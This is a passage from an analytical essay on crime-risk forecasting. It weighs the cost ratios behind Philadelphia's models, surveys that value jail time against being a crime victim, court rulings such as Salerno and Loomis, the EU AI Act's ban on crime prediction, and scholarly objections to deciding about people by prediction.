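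In the model the department adopted in 2011, the ratio was about 2.6. Of the 18,812 cases the model flagged as high risk, 11,700 (62%) were false positives, and it missed 4,468 of the 11,580 cases that led to a serious charge. These errors fit the stated ratio, since there were only 1.6 false positives for every correct flag. On an older group of cases, though, the model flagged only 35% of serious offenders, compared with 61% in the data used to build it.

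Some of the false positives were people who offended later than forecast. Within eight years, 45% of the older high-risk cases had led to a serious charge, compared with 14% of the low-risk cases. But more than half of the high-risk group still had no such charge, and almost any forecast is more likely to come true over a longer follow-up.

Staffing thus played a large part in Philadelphia's choice of ratio. Barnes and Hyatt describe a false positive as an unwarranted use of the agency's resources. A probationer might also count the shifts missed for extra appointments, or the greater chance that an officer would notice a broken rule. A court should not use the department's ratio to decide who goes to prison, because a needless year in prison is far worse than a year of needless appointments. Berk and colleagues said their forecast was not meant for that purpose.

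### Jail compared with being a victim

The US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Salerno* (1987) that the state may detain a defendant before trial if its interest in public safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but it did not explain how to weigh them. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the American law professors Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson take that test as given, without endorsing it. They try to measure the two interests by asking people to imagine both being detained and being the victim of a crime. Anyone who thinks that liberty and safety may not be traded in this way would reject the test itself.

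Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between options such as a month in jail and a burglary. Someone who chose the month in jail might next have to choose between a year in jail and a burglary. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The questions asked respondents about themselves rather than strangers because, as Stevenson explains in UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, people tend to assume that a stranger facing jail has done something wrong, and to care less about what he suffers.

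The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Answers were similar across race, sex and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

The law presumes defendants innocent before trial, so Stevenson and Mayson count the loss to everyone detained, including those who would have offended. On these figures, a month's detention is worthwhile only if it prevents, on average, at least one serious assault, ten robberies or 30 burglaries for each person held. They cite a study of COMPAS in which only 2.5% of defendants in the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to hold 40 of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. To justify that, it would have to treat a month in jail as one-fortieth as bad as the respondents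 did. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose risk is high enough.

That conclusion is convincing for burglary and robbery but less so for the most serious crimes, which the survey left out. About 6% of the people flagged in Philadelphia were charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, or roughly one in 380 each month. Detaining that group would pass the same test if people thought being the victim of such a crime was at least as bad as spending 380 months, or about 32 years, in jail. Many people would surely think being killed is that bad, but fewer would think so of being shot at and missed.

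The figure of 30 burglaries also depends on each day in jail being as bad as the first. The first may well be the worst, since people can lose their jobs as soon as they are arrested. Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, a review for a group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, reports that even one day of detention disrupts people's work. If later days are easier, a month in jail is less bad than 30 burglaries.

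Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth (2021) independently invented the same method to test whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm that crimes cause. They found that some crimes routinely bring grossly disproportionate sentences. All four researchers describe their results together in *Choosing Freedom*, published in Inquest. Unlike Stevenson and Mayson, Bambauer and Roth found a clear difference between the sexes, with women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. The four also acknowledge that people may be bad at imagining experiences they haven't had, and that the method leaves out harm to families and neighbours. People who had been in jail gave similar answers, which eases the worry about imagination but doesn't address the omitted harm.

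### What detention does to defendants

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) measured some of the harm directly. They used court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami, where chance largely determined whether a defendant got a strict or lenient bail judge.

Detention made a conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also seemed to reduce formal employment and the use of unemployment and tax benefits. Dobbie and colleagues think that jail weakens a defendant's position in plea bargaining, and that the conviction then makes it harder to find work. A mistaken forecast at a bail hearing can therefore leave a harmless man with a criminal record, which will raise his later risk scores.

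The study also found that detained defendants committed fewer crimes and missed fewer hearings before trial, but that detention had no detectable effect on future crime. If detention mostly postpones crimes, the share it prevents (*e* in the formula) is much smaller than an estimate based on the pretrial figures, and the threshold should be much higher. These results describe defendants whom some judges would detain and others would release, so they may not hold for people whom every judge would detain.

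In a later paper, Dobbie and Yang (2021) put the average economic loss at almost $30,000 for each person detained before trial. They also found that counties which detained more defendants had more poverty and less employment, although poverty could itself lead to more detention. Adding the $30,000 to the survey's valuation of jail could count some losses twice, because respondents may already have considered the effect on their jobs. The $30,000 estimate also excludes fear, humiliation and the loss of freedom itself.

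### How people feel about being judged by statistics

Some people object to a forecast even when they lose little time or money because of it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in a British city about invented cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance, moved a passenger off an overbooked flight, or froze a bank account on suspicion of money laundering. Eight of them had had an account frozen in real life.

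Several participants objected to statistical inference itself. One thought it might be unfair to decide about a man just by comparing him with other people, because "he isn't the same person". Others disliked that nobody could negotiate with the system. But one participant accepted the refusal of a loan to someone with existing debts, and thought that a driver who had caused many accidents deserved to pay more. Participants were also more comfortable when the person could have acted differently or could still change the result. This resembles Miller and Morris's distinction between forecasts based on a person's own acts and forecasts based on what similar people did.

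Nineteen people discussing strangers are too few to show what the public thinks, and the interviews didn't measure how much anyone would give up to avoid such a decision. In two larger online studies, Binns and colleagues tested whether a better explanation made decisions seem fairer. The style of explanation mattered mainly when people saw several styles side by side, so there may be no wording that removes the objection.

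### Comparing the ratios

The next table puts the various ratios into the basic formula.

| Whose judgement | What they compared | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | Convicting an innocent person is 10 times as bad as freeing a guilty one | 91% |
| Most Americans surveyed by Garrett and Mitchell | The same two errors are equally bad | 50% |
| Philadelphia officials, first murder forecast | Missing a future killer is 10 times as bad as needless supervision | 9% |
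| Philadelphia officials, 2011 model | Missing a serious offender is 2.6 times as bad as needless supervision | 28% |
| Median respondent on jail | A month in jail is as bad as a serious assault | 50%, or 100% if the offender's own loss counts |

Much of this spread reflects differences between the treatments and the crimes. Officials who would supervise someone more closely at a 9% risk of killing could, without contradicting themselves, refuse to jail anyone at a 50% risk of burglary. But part of the spread depends on who was asked. The Philadelphia officials would never receive the extra supervision themselves and might be blamed for a killing they had failed to predict, whereas Stevenson and Mayson's respondents had to imagine both being jailed and being the victim of a crime.

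According to Inquest, researchers have also used the jail survey's method to value police stops and arrests, forced stays in hospital, and false accusations. The Vera Institute's *The Social Costs of Policing* gathers evidence that police stops can harm people's health and schooling, and that people who have been arrested are more likely to lose their jobs. But a forecast can hurt someone who hasn't been arrested or openly accused. None of these valuations covers the stigma of being on a list of dangerous people, or years of being treated as a suspect. A man on Chicago's list might have had police come to his door in front of his neighbours, and detectives look at him first after each shooting.

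Some of these losses would be hard to survey, because the people affected don't know the cause. A driver whom the police stopped because of the Border Patrol's algorithm may think they stopped him for speeding, and a customer may never learn that a fraud forecast closed her account. If an agency leaves such losses out of *C*₁, it will set its threshold too low. A violent crime also spreads fear among people who were not its victims, and if the agency leaves that fear out of *C*₂, it will set its threshold too high.

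## Rules proposed for when a forecast may decide

A cost ratio can give a threshold, but it can't settle whether a flagged person should get a hearing or who has to prove the forecast is good enough. Courts, legislators and scholars have proposed rules for these questions, mostly for detention. To compare the rules, suppose the police have just charged Allen with the robbery and a program rates him as high risk. A judge could hold him until his trial. His bank could close his account because another program predicts fraud. A city agency could offer him job training in the hope that he won't rob anyone again.

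### Detention that courts do not call punishment

*United States v. Salerno* tested a 1984 law that let federal judges hold a defendant before trial if no condition of release would reasonably protect other people. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as a Mafia boss, argued that this was punishment without a conviction. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Congress had meant to prevent danger and that the detention was not excessive for that purpose.

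The majority relied heavily on the law's safeguards. The law covered only certain serious charges, including violent crimes. The defendant had a lawyer and could cross-examine witnesses, the prosecution had to prove the danger by "clear and convincing evidence", and the judge had to give written reasons that a higher court could review at once. A judge could detain Allen for an armed robbery under this law, but would first have to consider whether a curfew or supervision would be enough. However, the Court never said how high the risk must be, and no standard of proof can settle that, as Miller and Morris pointed out about mental patients.

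Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the majority's reasoning would permit almost anything. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the violent crime and responding with a dusk-to-dawn curfew for every unemployed person. Since the aim would be safety, the majority would have to classify the curfew as regulation too. Allen's score is high partly because he has no job, so the example is close to his case.

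Ten years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the Court extended the same reasoning to people who had finished their sentences. Leroy Hendricks had abused children repeatedly over several decades and admitted that he could not control the urge when under stress. As his prison term ended, Kansas committed him under a new law on sexually violent predators. The Court upheld the commitment by five votes to four. It said that danger alone is ordinarily not enough to justify commitment, but the Kansas law also required proof of a mental abnormality or personality disorder and a court review every year. In 2002 the Court added that the state must show that the person has serious difficulty controlling their behaviour. Allen, who has no such disorder, could not be held under this rule however high his score was.

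Justice Stephen Breyer objected that Kansas had given Hendricks hardly any treatment until his sentence was over. He asked, in effect, why the state had waited if it wanted to treat him.

The European Court of Human Rights paid more attention to how detainees lived. In 1986 a German court sentenced a man known as M. to five years for attempted murder and robbery, followed by preventive detention, which the law then limited to ten years. Parliament removed the limit in 1998, even for people already detained, and M. stayed locked up after his ten years ended in 2001. In *M. v. Germany* (2009) the European court ruled that his original conviction could not justify the extra time, and that the detention was a penalty, whatever German law called it, because M. lived in a wing of an ordinary prison under much the same conditions as convicts. Germany had therefore increased his punishment retroactively.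 Conditions also made a difference in 2018, when the same court accepted the detention of another man in a separate centre that offered him psychiatric treatment.

*State v. Loomis* concerned the use of a risk score in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a stolen car that the police linked to a shooting. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the company kept its formula secret and that the scores described groups rather than him. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must also include a warning about the secret formula, the reliance on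 group data and the doubts about racial fairness.

These limits are hard to enforce. The court still allowed judges to consider a score when deciding whether an offender could live safely in the community, and for many defendants the only alternative is prison. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find another reason for a sentence, and nobody can tell whether that reason would have seemed enough without the score.

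### The European ban and the word "solely"

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate somebody. The Act's preamble lists nationality, debts, number of children and type of car as examples of characteristics. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the reason for the ban is that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour.

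The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Even without such facts, a system may fall outside the ban if it takes other elements into account. The European Commission says these must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force could not avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The Commission otherwise leaves the question to be decided case by case.

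In one of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant consults a tool trained on criminal records, age group, social behaviour, income and employment. The Commission considers this lawful because the judge's own assessment rests on facts linked to a crime. A judge could therefore look at a score that Allen's unemployment had raised, provided the judge also considered the evidence of the robbery. That evidence is the same for Baker, so the whole difference between their scores could still come from characteristics that the police could not have used alone. In practice the ban protects defendants much less than it protects people who are not suspected of anything.

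The ban is strict where the police have no crime to investigate. The Commission thinks it probably covers a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score, and leads the police to register them, check on them more often and refer them to youth care services. Chicago's first list also relied on people's connections, but it forecast who would be murdered. A similar list in Europe might fall outside the ban, since Article 5(1)(d) applies only to forecasts that someone will commit a crime.

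Whether the ban in Article 5(1)(d) applies to Allen's bank depends on why the bank made the forecast, though Allen loses his account either way. The ban does not apply if the bank profiles customers to protect its own money, even if the losses it fears come from crime. It can apply if the bank profiles them because the law requires it to look for money launderers, unless the bank uses only the objective data specified in that law and a person checks the result. A separate ban on social scoring may protect Allen if the bank used irrelevant data or treated him more harshly than his conduct justified.

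The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists other forecasts as falling outside the ban, including those about places, companies and administrative offences. It adds that the Act does not cover systems used only for national security. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

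The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the amendment repealed nothing already in force. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, still lists crime prediction among the banned practices.

But the amendment weakened protection for people like Allen. Crime forecasts that the ban does not cover count as "high-risk" systems, and the police and courts that use them will need trained staff who can understand and overrule them. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, a forecast that is not based "solely" on profiling is neither banned by the Act nor subject to most of its safeguards, although data protection and criminal procedure law still apply.

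Enforcement has been slow. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that no regulator had announced any action under them. It says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, but the Commission told Xinhua that enforcement would begin in August 2026. National authorities can also act under other rules. Dutch probation staff used OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that OxRec's risk estimates were wrong in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the probation service to fix the tool or stop using it.

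### Seven objections and a burden of proof

The EU's ban depends on what a forecast is based on. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make seven objections to "predictive optimization" as a method, whatever data it uses. They define it as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction.

1. A correct forecast can lead to a useless or harmful decision. A student may be likely to leave college because she is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that.
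2. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else. One health company wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their costs, which can be low because a patient has trouble getting care.
3. The people a model learned from differ from the people it judges. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's original data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention.
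4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately. Some crimes, for example, are decisions of a moment.
5. Errors fall more heavily on some groups, and adjusting the software leaves the causes of the difference in place. A court might achieve more by helping defendants get to their hearings.
6. A real chance to challenge a decision takes staff and time, which eats up the savings that made automation attractive. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the parents had no effective way to object.
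7. People change their behaviour to get a better score. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that some people need rough treatment, and most can guess which answer is safer.

Wang and colleagues checked these objections against eight systems, including COMPAS and tools for hiring, lending and child protection, and found at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations of objection and system. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because they chose the eight partly for having important, well-documented decisions, and the evidence for one of them, a life insurance tool, was only partial on every point. Several objections also apply to human judgement; a judge, for example, can't observe unreported crime either.

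At present, campaigners and researchers usually have to show that a system does harm after an agency has started using it. Wang and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers and the agencies that use their tools, who would have to answer each objection before using a system, with a list of 27 questions as a guide. This proposal doesn't require every objection to be right. In the draft of their paper, they called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published version, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), they instead wrote that the problems cause the method "to fail on its own terms".

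The burden of justification is heavier when a government decides rather than a company, when the consequences are severe, when the decision restricts someone rather than offering an opportunity, and when the person can't go elsewhere. Detaining Allen therefore requires the most justification. His bank has less to prove if another bank will take him, but much more if it shares its fraud warning with other banks. An offer of job training needs the least justification.

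Wang and colleagues also compare forecasts with possible alternatives. They imagine a state that drops its minimum driving age and licenses any teenager whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. In this example, wealth and neighbourhood predict crashes, so teenagers from richer families get licences, some families move house to improve their scores, and rejected teenagers never learn why. An age limit is also a crude forecast and keeps many careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, but everyone can understand it and will meet it by waiting.

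### The case against refusing to predict

Defenders of forecasting reply, much as Greenwood does, that officials without a model would still have to choose people somehow. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang call the method likely to replace a model the "bureaucratic counterfactual". In a study of housing vouchers, they found that agencies without a model used priority categories reflecting a loose mix of aims, including health needs, local ties and old ideas about the deserving poor. Officials rarely test whether such categories achieve their purpose, and organised groups can lobby to be included, whereas a model at least requires somebody to write down a goal.

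Wang and colleagues grant much of this and add that human judgement can be noisy, costly and biased. But they answer that officials could test their rules without turning them into forecasts, and that simple formulas worked out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. They also accept that a forecasting system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would do serious harm. The two sides therefore largely agree on the comparison, but disagree about who should have to carry it out and what happens until someone does.

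An agency with 50 training places and 500 applicants has to turn most of them away, whether or not it uses a model. It could hold a lottery among everyone who qualifies, which Wang and colleagues suggest for some scarce goods but not for bail. The bank does not have to close the account, because it can leave it open and watch for an actual suspicious payment.

### Whether a criminal charge makes a difference

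*Salerno* lets the state detain a dangerous defendant, but not an equally dangerous person whom nobody has charged. Sandra Mayson challenged this difference in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018). Suppose Allen and his neighbour each have a 10% chance of seriously injuring someone within six months, but the police have charged only Allen. If the state may not lock up the neighbour, Mayson argues, it may not lock up Allen to prevent the same risk.

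She considers what might set Allen apart. The charge may be evidence that he is dangerous, but the 10% estimate already includes it. He may deserve to lose his liberty for the robbery, but no court has convicted him. The police already have him in custody, which makes detention convenient but not fairer. Her argument does not cover the risk that he will disrupt his trial by fleeing or threatening witnesses, because only a defendant poses that risk.

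A prosecutor might answer that people lose some protection once there is good evidence against them. Floud and Young held that people keep the presumption of harmlessness until they forfeit the presumption of innocence, which Allen would not do before a conviction. To justify detaining him earlier, the prosecutor would have to explain why mere suspicion of one crime should lower the level of risk at which the state may act, and not just raise the estimate of his risk.

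Equal treatment could also make things worse for the neighbour, because a government that accepted Mayson's principle could start detaining people nobody has charged. States already confine some uncharged people, such as carriers of dangerous diseases, so the principle needs a separate argument about how high the risk must be to justify detention. The principle is useful in practice as a check on judges and legislators, who may find a 10% risk alarming in a defendant but tolerable in everyone else. The same check would work for a bank, which can't give Allen's risk as its reason for dropping him if it would keep an equally risky customer who had never been arrested.

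### Predicting trouble and knowing what would help

Allen would lose nothing if the agency offered him job training he didn't need, but the forecast may be a poor guide to whether training would help him. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically. Applying one of its examples to a college with 16 students gives nine who will pass, three who will fail only because their maths is weak, three who will fail only because they work too many hours at a job, and one who will fail for both reasons.

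A perfect forecast identifies the seven students who would fail without help. If the college tutors all seven in maths, three will pass. A simple maths test identifies only four students, but tutoring those four also produces three passes. The test is worse at predicting who will fail, but the college gets the same benefit from a little over half as much tutoring. Liu and colleagues prove that, in models of this kind, a forecast of the outcome is the best guide to action only if a single action is decisive.

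Detention almost always works in the short run, because a man in a cell can't rob a shop, whatever his reasons for robbing. A judge can therefore detain Allen knowing only that he is dangerous, while an agency that wants to help him has to know why. This may be why forecasts of crime lead so easily to confinement.

Chelsea Barabas and colleagues made a similar point about courts in *Interventions over Predictions* (2018). They argued that researchers should use machine learning to look for possible causes of crime, then test with causal methods whether changing those causes reduces it. A court would then ask whether Allen robbed the shop because of debt, addiction or something else, and what could be done about it. This would be a better use of the fact that he is unemployed than giving him a longer sentence because of it. But the approach is slow because it needs experiments and years of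 follow-up, and the judge at Allen's bail hearing has to decide today. Finding the cause may also require more intrusive questions than a short risk scale does.

Trials and evaluations show that a good forecast does not always lead to a good result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used student data to guide their work, and graduation rose by seven percentage points. The early-warning system in Wisconsin's schools had little or no effect. An earlier trial tested a tool closer to what Barabas and colleagues wanted. It recommended the training programme likely to help each jobseeker most, but caseworkers largely ignored it.

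When help is harmless to those who don't need it, an agency can also do more by offering it more widely than by improving its forecasts. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) models an agency that wants to find the neediest fifth of a population. If its forecast explains a quarter of the differences between people and it can screen one person in five, the paper's formula implies that it will find about 44% of them. Improving the forecast until it explains 45% of the differences raises this to about 54%, while screening two people in five with the original forecast raises it to about 69%. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same pattern, though the better choice also depends on what each option costs.

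The same advice would do serious harm if applied to detention, where doubling the number of people flagged means locking up many more harmless people. It applies only to real offers of help. The children in the European Commission's example were also referred to a "care" service, but the police had put them on a register and were watching them. If Allen's training place comes with a police file, or if refusing it raises his score, the agency is restricting him and should meet the tests for restrictions.

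### Where the tests agree and where they conflict

The table applies each test to the three decisions. Mayson and Barabas did not discuss bank accounts, so their entries in that column are inferences from their reasoning.

| Test | Detaining Allen before trial | Closing his account | Offering him training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salerno* | Allowed after a full hearing if no lesser measure is enough | Does not bind a private bank | Allowed |
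| *Hendricks* | Does not apply before trial; would not cover him after his sentence | Does not bind a private bank | Allowed |
| *M. v. Germany* | Does not apply before trial; would forbid a retroactive extension later | Does not apply | Allowed |
| *Loomis*, if extended to bail | Score may inform the judge but not decide | Does not apply | Allowed |
| EU Article 5(1)(d) | Allowed if the judge also relies on facts about the crime | Mostly allowed if the bank is protecting its own money | Allowed, unless it is part of a police forecast based only on his profile |
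| Wang and colleagues | Illegitimate until the court answers all seven objections | Lighter burden if he can bank elsewhere | Lightest burden |
| Mayson | Only if the state would detain an equally risky person without a charge | Only if the bank would drop an equally risky customer with no arrest | Allowed |
| Barabas and colleagues | Not a good use of prediction | Look first for what is causing the risk | Best use, if it addresses a cause |

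No test forbids a voluntary offer of help, and every test that covers detention requires more than a score. The tests differ most on prior conduct. The American and European courts require a charge or conviction for detention, and the EU exempts forecasts that accompany facts about a crime. Mayson treats an unproved charge only as evidence, which gives the state no extra authority to act on a risk. Allen's single charge can't satisfy both views, but a long record like Hendricks's can, because it is strong evidence as well as proof of wrongdoing.

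Nearly all the tests take severity into account, but the EU's ban depends on the data behind a forecast. It forbids the police to use a forecast based only on profiling, even to choose whom to inspect, while it lets a judge consult one based partly on profiling before jailing someone. Wang and colleagues would put the greater burden on the judge. The EU's approach is easier to apply, since a regulator can check a system's data more easily than it can foresee every use, but it gives people facing jail less protection than people facing inspection.

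*Salerno* and *Loomis* differ widely on notice and appeal. Salerno's lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses against him, whereas Loomis could check the answers that went into his score but not how the company weighted them. Wang and colleagues think a person needs access to both the answers and the weights, along with an explanation and somebody who can correct the result. A bank may have good reason to delay notice, because warning a real fraudster gives him time to move the money. That risk justifies a short account freeze more easily than a permanent closure without reasons, and an independent reviewer could see the evidence even when the customer can't.

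Periodic review is standard for long detention. Kansas had to re-examine Hendricks's case every year, and a federal defendant's detention ends with the trial. M. also had regular reviews, but they did not make his detention lawful. A review helps only if the person can affect its outcome, as England's IPP prisoners found when they could not get places on the courses they needed. None of these rules requires a bank to review a closed account, although a fraud warning can stay on a customer's record for years.

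Compensation is the condition most neglected in these tests. The European court awarded M. €50,000 because Germany had broken the law, not because anyone had shown that he was harmless. Some countries pay defendants whom they detained and later acquitted, but an acquittal concerns only the charge and doesn't show whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Nobody can tell which detainees would not have offended, so a state that wanted to compensate them would have to pay everyone it detained on a forecast, including those who would have offended. Defenders of the quarantine model could accept this, because they think the state owes something to anyone it confines to protect others.
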